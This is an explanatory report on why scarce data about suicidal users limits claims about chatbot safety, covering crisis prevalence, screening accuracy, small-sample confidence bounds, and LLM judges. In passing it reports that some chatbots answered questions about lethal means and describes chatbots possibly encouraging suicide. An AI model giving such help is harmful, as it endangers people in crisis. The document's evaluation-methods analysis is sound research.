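# How scarce data on suicidal users limits what is known about the safety of conversational AI

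## Suicidal users and the safety claims made about chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which learn how to reply from huge amounts of text. People use them for help with homework, recipes and legal letters, and sometimes tell them about thoughts of suicide. Companies, regulators and researchers all make claims about how safely chatbots handle crisis conversations, in which the user shows signs of suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life), self-injury or another acute danger. The evidence for those claims is more limited than the volume of chatbot use would suggest, because few conversations are crisis conversations and researchers see only some of them.

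Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 conversations drawn at random from a chatbot's traffic, and ten of them come from ten different suicidal users. The figure of ten is hypothetical, since the real share depends on the product and on how one counts. If the chatbot does well in the other 9,990 conversations and fails in five of the ten, its overall success rate is 99.95%, even though it failed half of the suicidal users. If it had failed all ten, the overall rate would still be 99.90%. Suicidal users are a high-risk subgroup, meaning the small part of a user population in which serious harm is most likely, and their share of the whole population is the base rate. When the base rate is this low, an average over all users is a poor measure of how well the chatbot responds to the subgroup.

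### How clinicians grade suicidal thoughts

The word "suicidal" covers a wide range of states. A standard interview for telling them apart, the *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, has five levels of ideation:

1. a wish to be dead or not to wake up (passive ideation);
2. active thoughts of killing oneself, with nothing more specific;
3. active thoughts that include a possible method, without intent to act;
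4. active thoughts with some intent to act, without a specific plan;
5. a plan worked out at least in part, with some intent to carry it out.

*Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on drug trials, lists five categories of suicidal behaviour: death by suicide, an attempt, an attempt that something or someone interrupts, an attempt that the person breaks off, and preparation. The Columbia form defines an attempt as a potentially self-injurious act with at least some wish to die, whether or not any injury follows. The guidance has a separate category for non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI), deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. Many studies count NSSI together with suicidal ideation, so their totals mix people in rather different situations.

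Two shorter instruments are common in this literature. Item 9 of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. A positive answer can therefore mean passive ideation or something closer to non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) consists of four yes-or-no questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, with a fifth about current suicidal thoughts for anyone who answers yes to any of the four.

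### How common each outcome is

The best current US figures come from a government survey of more than 60,000 people. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, reported these rates for 2025:

| In the past year | Adults (18 and over) | Adolescents (12–17) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% (13.9 million) | 10.3% (2.6 million) |
| Made a suicide plan | 1.8% (4.9 million) | 5.1% (1.3 million) |
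| Attempted suicide | 0.9% (2.3 million) | 2.9% (738,000) |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | no figure | 11.2% (2.8 million) |

Suicide deaths are far rarer than suicidal thoughts or attempts. In *Mortality in the United States*, Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026) counted 48,789 suicides in 2025 from provisional death records, compared with 48,824 in 2024. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives an age-adjusted rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people for 2024. Dividing the survey totals by the deaths gives roughly 340 people aged 12 or over with serious thoughts of suicide, and about 60 with an attempt, for every person who died. The ratio for attempts is imprecise, and WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports only that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult death worldwide.

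These ratios limit what a chatbot study can observe. If 10,000 adult users resembled the general US population, a researcher who followed them for a year could expect about 530 to have serious suicidal thoughts, 90 to attempt suicide and one or two to die by suicide. Researchers therefore measure suicidal thoughts, or only the chatbot's words, as imperfect proxies for suicide. Butt, Randall and colleagues point out in *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, the suicide chapter of England's national mental health survey for 2023/4, that most people who report suicidal thoughts do not go on to die by suicide, and that they differ in age and sex from people who do. In England, women report attempts somewhat more often than men, but men are three times as likely to die by suicide.

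The rates also depend on how the question is asked, and even large, well-run surveys leave them uncertain. The English survey found past-year suicidal thoughts in 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74, and attempts in 1.0%. Its interviewers asked about any thought of taking one's life, even one the person would never act on, which is a broader measure than the American "serious thoughts". Participants also generally disclosed more on a laptop than face to face with an interviewer. In the US survey, 11.2% of adolescents said they had injured themselves, but another 8.5% either declined to answer (5.6%) or were unsure (2.9%).

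### Users, patients and conversations

Chatbot studies count suicidal users, suicidal patients and crisis conversations, and a rate for one is weak evidence about the others. Suicidal users are people who have suicidal thoughts, whether or not anyone knows about them. Suicidal patients are people whom a health service has seen, and crisis conversations are pieces of text.

Studies of patients miss many suicidal people. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) found that 50.3% of such adults had received any mental health treatment in the past year. The figure was 42.6% among men and 26.1% among people without health insurance. A study that recruits through clinics therefore draws on only about half of the group, and men and the uninsured are underrepresented in that half. Hospital records cover even fewer people. *Emergency Department Visits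 for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, reports an average of 13,857 such visits a month in 2024, or about 166,000 over the year, when an estimated 2.9 million people reported an attempt. The data leave out some hospitals, but far too few to explain the difference.

The step from users to conversations changes the numbers even more. Imagine 1,000 users who each hold 200 conversations a year. Fifty of them have serious thoughts of suicide at some point. Twenty of the fifty ever mention it to the chatbot, in five conversations each. Then 5% of users are suicidal, 2% visibly so, and 0.05% of conversations are crisis conversations. All three figures are correct, and a press release could quote any of them. (These numbers are made up too. Measuring the real ones is a problem of its own.)

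The thirty silent users in that example are the main problem. Lisa Horowitz, who led the development of the ASQ toolkit, says in NIMH's *Intramural Researchers Develop Suicide Risk Screening Toolkit for Medical Settings* that people who come to emergency departments with physical complaints will most likely not discuss suicidal thoughts unless someone asks directly. Chatbot users aren't necessarily more forthcoming, though some may well be. The FDA guidance recommends active questioning in drug trials for a related reason. In earlier analyses, staff searched trial records for suicidal events after the fact and found relatively few, and the descriptions were incomplete. Reviewing chat logs afterwards has much the same limitations.

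Grading a case from a chat log is even harder. A complete Columbia rating draws on whatever family, clinicians and medical records can add, but the only evidence about the user in a chat log is what they typed. Levels 3 and 4 differ by whether the person has some intent to act, so a reader often cannot tell them apart unless the chatbot asked about intent.

### Five things "safe" can mean

The statement that a chatbot is safe for suicidal users can contain at least five separate claims:

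- it recognises the risk;
- it gives no harmful help;
- it offers crisis resources, such as a helpline number;
- it keeps engaging well after that first response;
- it improves what happens to the person.

A chatbot can satisfy one of these and fail another. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found mixed results. The largest test in the review collected 9,000 responses from three chatbots, all now several generations old, to questions that experts had sorted by risk. All three appeared to recognize the questions in the highest risk class, which they declined to answer, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between low, medium and high risk, and two of them directly answered questions about lethal means.

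Newer chatbots, too, can offer resources without engaging well with the user. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, which is close to what California has required of companion chatbots since January 2026. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. On average, the least persistent chatbot continued through 0.01 refusals and the most persistent through 9.94. The most persistent model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject, while the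 Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely recommended outside help again.

It is easy to check a transcript for crisis resources such as a helpline number, but the transcript may not include everything a user of the product would see. Nepal and colleagues accessed the models through a programming interface, and consumer apps may add their own safety layers. Only a test of the whole product can show an end-to-end failure, in which no part of the product gives the response that the study requires. A transcript can also show harmful help, although someone with clinical knowledge has to judge what counts as harmful for that user at that moment.

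A transcript shows everything the chatbot wrote, but there is no standard for judging how well it engaged with a suicidal user. Nobody has established, for example, how often a chatbot should repeat a referral that the user has refused, and Nepal and colleagues leave that question open. Transcripts also give only partial evidence of whether a chatbot recognises suicidal users. A reader can see when a chatbot passes over an explicit disclosure, but cannot identify suicidal users whose messages gave no sign of it. Any estimate of how many at-risk users a chatbot recognises therefore needs information from outside the chat, such as a questionnaire filled in by the same users.

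There is no record of what happens to the person afterwards unless they come back and write about it. The review by Elbarbary and colleagues accordingly has little evidence on outcomes. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal ideation, but the reviewers rated the survey as a high concern for bias. A small randomised trial in emergency departments found that a purpose-built chatbot improved the delivery of recommended care, but this doesn't establish an effect on suicide. The reviewers conclude that clinically designed chatbots do well and commercial ones badly, since none of 29 commercial apps gave an adequate crisis response. That may be right, but the evidence for the two groups comes from different measures. One of the studies favourable to clinically designed chatbots scored its chatbot on measures such as ease of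 use, emotional support and user satisfaction, while the commercial apps had to meet criteria for handling a crisis.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the LLM judge

Claims about recognition usually come with two numbers, sensitivity (the share of people truly at risk whom a test flags) and specificity (the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag). For example, *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (2012), the original study of this four-question test, reports on 524 emergency patients aged 10 to 21, of whom 98 were at elevated risk according to a longer questionnaire. The four questions flagged 95 of the 98 and missed three, a sensitivity of 96.9%. Of the 426 patients not at elevated risk, the questions cleared 373 and wrongly flagged 53, a specificity of 87.6%.

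Those are strong results for a test that takes 20 seconds, but their practical value depends on how common elevated risk is among the people tested. Only 4% of the patients who had come for medical or surgical reasons were at elevated risk, against 47% of the psychiatric patients. Among the medical patients, a negative result was correct 99.7% of the time, but a nurse who cleared every one of them without asking anything would have been right 95.9% of the time. In the 10,000 conversations of the opening example, a detector with the ASQ's accuracy would catch nine or ten of the ten crisis conversations and raise about 1,240 false alarms. The sensitivity estimate is also less certain than the specificity estimate because it is based on 98 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 91.3% to 99.4%. With ten cases, the interval would be far wider.

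Calculating both numbers requires knowing who is truly at risk. The ASQ study used a longer questionnaire to judge this, which itself depends on what patients were willing to say. Chatbot research often relies on a person who reads the transcript, and increasingly on an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores conversations in place of a human rater. Researchers use LLM judges because of the volume of text. The 17 chatbots in the study by Nepal and colleagues, for example, produced 41,450 replies. One model decided during each conversation whether a reply contained a referral, and a second coded the replies afterwards for their content. A member of the research team then coded 100 replies without seeing the second model's labels, and agreed with that model on 901 of 991 individual judgments.

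That is a decent check for the kind of question they asked. Its main limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a single human rater can't show how often two people would have agreed. The two models agreed on whether a referral was present in 98.6% of replies, which shows consistency, but they would also agree if both made the same mistake. Spotting a referral is also much easier than spotting a person at risk. If a judge and a chatbot both miss the same indirect hint, the judge never labels the chat a crisis conversation, and the chatbot's failure isn't counted.

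## What a small number of cases can establish

The calculation behind the ASQ's confidence interval works for any number of cases, so an evaluator can use it to work out in advance how many suicidal users they need data on to support a given claim about a chatbot. The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named study. The base rate throughout is 0.15%, or 15 suicidal users in every 10,000.

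### When a test finds no failures

Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot with n suicidal users and it responds adequately to every one. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate p may not be. If the chatbot fails each user independently with probability p, it gets through all n without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that level of confidence, is the p at which this probability drops to 5%:

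(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to the rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), using the example of a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback return to this example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). In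 1995, when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, recommended the 3/n formula for any series of more than 30 patients.

For a chatbot with no observed failures, the bounds look like this:

| Suicidal users tested | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound | Random users to screen at a 0.15% base rate |
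|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 6,700 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 67,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 667,000 |

To show that a chatbot fails fewer than 1% of suicidal users, an evaluator needs at least 299 of them and no failures. One failure raises the requirement to 473 users, and two raise it to 628. An evaluator who draws users at random would have to screen about 200,000 people to expect 300 suicidal ones, and about 220,000 to be fairly sure of getting that many. These screening figures assume that the evaluator can recognise every suicidal user in the sample, which isn't possible from chat logs alone.

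It is easy to put the wrong n into the formula. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, includes a random sample of 600 conversations. Six were crisis conversations, and the chatbot handled all of them properly. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.5%, which is 3 divided by 600. This is a bound on the share of all conversations in which a suicidal user is present and the chatbot fails. For the failure rate among crisis conversations, n is 6 and the upper bound is 39%.

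The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the population of interest. A bound based on three hundred volunteers who describe their thoughts plainly applies only to people like them. People who only hint at their thoughts may fare much worse, and so may anyone who uses the next version of the model.

Winkler and colleagues object that the bound leaves out everything known before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, a description of which failure rates seemed plausible beforehand, and updates it with the data. For the contrast agent they chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 uneventful patients, the 95% bound was 0.11% instead of 1.8%, and almost all of that reduction came from the prior. A chatbot developer could build a prior from an earlier version's record,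 but retraining can change how a model handles suicidal users, so such a prior is harder to justify than one based on a similar drug. Even supposedly neutral priors can give very different bounds. With ten cases and no failures, the ones that Winkler and colleagues compare put the bound anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%.

### When a test finds some failures

The standard 95% error bar for a failure rate q observed over n questions is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for tests with many questions. It is unreliable in small tests, most visibly when q is zero and the error bar has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time,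 and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the approximation by working directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. If X is the number of failures in n cases and the evaluator observes k of them, the two ends of the 95% interval satisfy

P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower end, and P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper end.

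In the example that opened the report, the chatbot failed five of ten suicidal users. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that result runs from 18.7% to 81.3%. Ten cases are too few to determine whether the chatbot fails fewer than one suicidal user in five or more than four in five.

If none of n cases fails, the upper end of the standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. This is higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because the standard interval reserves 2.5% for each end, although a failure rate can't be lower than zero. As GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains, the interval then gives 97.5% confidence. Two evaluators can therefore correctly report upper bounds of 1.0% and 1.2% from the same 300 cases with no failures.

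Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation than the usual one, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 30 cases without a failure, the upper limits are 11.6% (Clopper–Pearson), 11.4% (Wilson) and 11.2% (Bayesian). Another 30 cases without a failure would lower the Clopper–Pearson limit to 6.0%, so the choice among these methods matters much less than the number of cases.

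### How averages hide the failures

A chatbot's overall failure rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (base rate × rate among suicidal users) + ((1 − base rate) × rate among everyone else)

If the chatbot fails 30% of suicidal users, the first term is 0.15% × 30%, or 0.045%. For a company with a million users, that is 450 people.

Trends in the overall failure rate are even less informative than its level. Suppose the chatbot also fails 0.5% of its other users in ordinary ways, such as answering a homework question wrong. The overall failure rate is then 0.54%. A new version cuts the ordinary failures to 0.4% but fails 60% of suicidal users instead of 30%. The overall rate drops to 0.49%, so a dashboard would show an improvement.

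The remedy is to report results for suicidal users separately, with an error bar based on the number of those users. Bowyer and colleagues likewise argue that the overall size of a benchmark with many sub-tasks is no reason to trust an error bar, because the sub-tasks differ and each one may be small.

### Comparing two chatbots

Many claims are comparative, for example that a new model is safer than the one it replaces. Miller adapts a standard formula for the number of cases that such a comparison needs. For two systems tested on separate groups of users it reduces to

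n per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For failure rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 suicidal users per chatbot. If 0.15% of users are suicidal, finding that many would require screening nearly 290,000 random users of each chatbot.

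The difference in this example is large, since one system fails twice as many suicidal users as the other. Yet with 100 cases per system, the evaluator would have only about a 27% chance of detecting it. A report of "no significant difference" from a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that the systems are equally safe.

Testing both systems on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because two models tend to do badly on the same questions, and that shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are compared. In the most favourable case, where the better chatbot fails only on cases that the worse one also fails, about 150 cases would be enough, instead of 430 per system. But pairing requires identical inputs, which researchers can get by sending both chatbots the same script. Conversations with real people in crisis can't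 be paired this way, because each person has only one conversation, and what they write next depends on the reply they got.

### Repeated answers are not new cases

Researchers often ask a chatbot each scripted question many times, because scripts are easy to repeat and the replies vary. Thirty questions asked 100 times each give 3,000 answers. If the chatbot answered well every time, the rule of three with n = 3,000 would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%.

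That calculation treats 100 answers to one question as if they were answers to 100 questions. The correction comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or village tend to resemble each other. Its main ingredient is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they always agree. With m answers per question, the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

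design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

At ρ = 0.5 and m = 100, the design effect is 50.5, so the 3,000 answers carry as much information as about 59 independent ones (3,000/50.5). The upper bound is then about 5%, fifty times the naive figure. Repeating each question more often barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of questions divided by ρ, which is 60 here. A test without failures gives no way to estimate ρ, because every answer is the same, so the evaluator has to take ρ from other data or assume a value.

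Real values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on school maths problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws of problems was 2.65 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation ρ between variants was about 0.74, and naive 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was typically below 0.04. Suicidal prompts that differ only in the user's name and age probably behave more like the maths templates, but an evaluator should measure this.

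The same arithmetic applies to real users. Three hundred crisis conversations from 60 people, five from each, provide about as much information as 100 independent cases at ρ = 0.5, so the upper bound rises from 1% to 3%.

Asking the same question many times is still useful, because a chatbot that mishandles it once in 50 attempts will usually pass a single test. For that particular question, 100 attempts are good evidence. Miller separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the randomness of the replies, and repetition reduces only the second. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance.

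### Most alarms are false when the base rate is low

So far the evaluator has known who is suicidal. In practice a detector usually has to find these users first and, as with the ASQ, its value depends on the base rate. Take a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, both excellent, and run it on 200,000 users, of whom 300 are suicidal:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
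| Suicidal | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Not suicidal | 1,997 | 197,703 | 199,700 |

Of the 2,282 flagged users, 285 are suicidal, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 12%. The same detector would reach 83% in a clinic where 5% of patients are suicidal. For even half the alarms to be correct at the lower base rate, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%.

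Psychiatrists have known about this problem since at least 1954, when Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* used suicide as an example of how hard it is to predict any infrequent event. A later study, *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, followed 4,800 people admitted to a Veterans Administration hospital. Many of its measures correlated with subsequent suicides and suicide attempts, but every effort to identify which patients these would be missed many cases and produced too many false alarms to be workable.

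Machine learning has not removed the difficulty. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found likelihood ratios of roughly 6 to 10. A likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The meta-analysis puts the base rate of suicide within a year in the general population at 0.01%, so a positive result would be correct 0.06% to 0.10% of the time. For repeat self-harm after a hospital stay for self-harm, the base rate is 16%, and a positive result would be correct 53% to 66% of the time. These algorithms predict future behaviour, which is harder than recognising that someone is suicidal now. The invented detector above has a far better ratio of 95.

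A detector with a low predictive value can still be useful. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a reply to critics of such tools, cites an economic study of primary care in the United States. The study found that a model that triggered safety planning and telephone calls could be cost-effective even if only 0.8% of its alarms preceded a suicide attempt, provided its specificity was 95%. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response they trigger. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it for each one who does would do little harm, but locking their accounts or sending the police to their homes would be hard to justify at that ratio.

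A bound that is cautious in one calculation can understate the risk in another. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. With no false positives in 13,000 tests, the rule of three gives a false-positive rate of up to 0.023%, which would mean the baby had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The observed false-positive rate of zero would have made the disorder certain. Using a prior based on expert advice, they estimated the chance at 5.3%. The high "conservative" false-positive rate had made the danger to the baby look smaller, and a developer who uses a worst-case false-alarm rate to calculate a suicide detector's predictive value will likewise underrate its alarms.

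### Correcting a measured rate

False alarms also inflate counts. The invented detector flags 2,282 of 200,000 users, or 1.14%, so counting every flag as correct would overestimate the number of suicidal users by a factor of more than seven. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they calculate that if 0.1% of what users view breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

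If the detector's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula is (0.0114 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), which gives back 0.15%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled calibration set, and their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both estimates.

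For rare cases, that uncertainty can be larger than the base rate being estimated. Suppose the evaluator believes the specificity is 99%. The corrected base rate comes out below zero if the true specificity is 99.2%, and at 0.36%, more than double the true rate, if it is 98.8%. Estimating the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 labelled conversations with users who aren't suicidal. An error in the sensitivity changes the result much less. If the sensitivity is 85% when the evaluator believes it is 95%, the corrected rate is 0.13%.

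Negative rates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems that suggest products or films missing from the catalogue, based one estimate of specificity on only three labelled examples, and three of the four rates corrected with that estimate fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula is also fragile when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero and magnifies every error.

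A judge that misses most failures creates the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in the conversations of AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of conversations, the true figure could be from 29% to 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can recover the true defect rate from that result. When an LLM judge reports no failures with suicidal users, the result is reassuring only if someone has shown that the judge catches the failures people find.

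The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the calibration set as on the data. A calibration set full of explicit statements about suicide will overstate the judge's sensitivity to hints, and the corrected rate will be too low. Dobi and colleagues guard against this by drawing their validation examples with the same sampling method as the data.

### The conversations nobody reviews

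Reading 100,000 conversations is too much work for clinicians, so they might review only the ones a judge flags as suspicious. This leads to verification bias, because the only known cases are those the judge was able to find.

Suppose 150 of the 100,000 conversations involve a crisis. The judge flags 90 of them, along with 1,000 harmless ones. Clinicians read all 1,090, confirm the 90, and find that the chatbot failed in three, a failure rate of 3.3%. In the other 60 crisis conversations, the users only hint at suicide. The judge misses the hints in all 60, and the chatbot misses them in 30. The chatbot's true failure rate is therefore 33 out of 150, or 22%. The judge's sensitivity is really 60%, but it looks perfect because the clinicians read only the conversations it flagged.

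Clinicians can find missed cases only by reading unflagged conversations, so hiring more of them to read flagged ones would not help. Only 60 of the 98,910 unflagged conversations are missed cases, so a clinician who reads 1,000 at random will more likely than not find none. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, or nearly 300 missed cases, which is five times the real number. Evaluators can get a better estimate by sampling the more suspicious unflagged conversations at a higher rate and weighting the results accordingly.

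### When one failure is enough

A single conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous help to a suicidal person may be unacceptable however many others went well, and the developer doesn't need 300 such cases to know it should act. One documented failure also refutes a claim that the chatbot never fails in that way. It can expose a specific cause, such as a safeguard that stops working late in a long conversation, and engineers can investigate that cause without knowing how often it occurs. Failure rates also tend to combine very different failures, such as forgetting to give a helpline number and actively encouraging suicide.

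The objection also applies to the 1% target. At the base rate used here, a chatbot with ten million users would have 15,000 suicidal ones, and a 1% failure rate would mean 150 failures. If the failure is grave enough, an evaluator might want to show that its rate is below 0.01%. That would take about 30,000 suicidal users without a failure. A random sample would need about 20 million users to include that many, which is far too many for evaluators to read. Confidence about such failures therefore has to come partly from understanding how they arise.

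A single failure is weak evidence on other questions, though. If it occurred in a sample of 300 suicidal users, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate runs from 0.008% to 1.8%. If it came to light through a news report or a lawsuit, there is no sample size from which to calculate a rate, and people heard about the case because something went wrong. A single failure also can't show whether one chatbot is safer than another, or whether failures are becoming more common.

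A single case also cannot show that a repair works in general. The developer can replay the conversation that went wrong, and 100 good replies would be solid evidence that the chatbot now handles that conversation. But if the correlation between those replies (ρ) is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence about suicidal users in general as two independent cases.

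## How many suicidal users appear in transcript collections

The base rate in the calculations above comes from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have chats that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, and the engineering institution IET calculated that the first figure could mean more than a million people in a typical week.

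### Users, messages and weeks

The user rate is higher than the message rate mainly because suicidal users also send many ordinary messages, as in the earlier example of 1,000 users. If a million users each sent 30 messages in a week (an invented average), OpenAI's rates would give 1,500 users and 15,000 messages, or ten messages per user if those users sent all of them.

They probably didn't, because the two rates also use different definitions. Someone who writes that they wish they were dead, without any plan or intent, counts towards the message rate but not the user rate. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI's post doesn't include that figure.

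The 0.15% figure also covers only one week. The share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed explicit signs every week, to 7.8%, if different people did so each week. That range is too wide for a useful comparison with the 1.8% of American adults who reported making a suicide plan in the past year.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but the post doesn't give its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. The company also warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change, so the October 2025 figures may no longer describe ChatGPT.

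At this scale, suicidal users are a small share of all users, but a company that has over a million of them a week has thousands of times the 300 cases it would need to put an upper bound of 1% on a failure rate. It still has to find these users and judge the replies they got. Using real traffic, OpenAI reports an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies that don't fully meet its standards for suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. The fall could have been from 30% to 10.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

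Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also has plenty of data. For a study of emotional conversations, it drew a random sample of 4,459,238 Claude.ai conversations from 13 days in April 2025. If one in 10,000 were a crisis conversation, the sample would contain about 450 of them. But in a December 2025 post on how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports how well its models do on tests about suicide and self-harm, and gives no figure for how often users discuss these subjects.

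### Mental-health conversations in WildChat

Researchers outside the companies mostly depend on public collections. One of the largest is WildChat, whose makers offered free access to ChatGPT and published the chats of users who consented. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 of these conversations. They wanted to know why published estimates of mental-health use vary so widely. One estimate found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, while another found that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions.

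The model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four scales: how central mental health was to it, how much the user was seeking help, how much clinical language it contained, and how severe the distress or crisis was. McBain and colleagues then counted conversations under two definitions. The conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, covered 1,317 conversations (0.21%). The expansive definition, which included any mental-health content, even if peripheral, covered 30,394 (4.90%), about 23 times as many.

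The 95% confidence interval for the expansive figure runs from 4.84% to 4.95%, but it covers only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes. To measure those, two researchers read 370 randomly selected conversations and marked each as mental-health related or not. They agreed on 94%, and a third researcher settled the other 22. Against these labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%.

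With a specificity of 95%, a classifier wrongly flags 5% of all unrelated conversations, which is more than the 4.90% it flagged in total. The Rogan–Gladen correction accordingly gives

(0.049 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = −0.1%

or, in effect, zero. Taken at face value, nearly all of the 30,394 conversations could be false alarms. The specificity is itself an estimate from about 330 conversations, and at the upper end of its confidence interval, 96.8%, the corrected rate would be about 2%.

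That reading is probably wrong, because the check doesn't seem to match either definition. McBain and colleagues also report that 67% of the classifier's positive results and 98% of its negative ones were correct. Together, the four percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Classifier: related | Classifier: not related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: related | 34 | 5 | 39 |
| Reviewers: not related | 17 | 314 | 331 |
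| Total | 51 | 319 | 370 |

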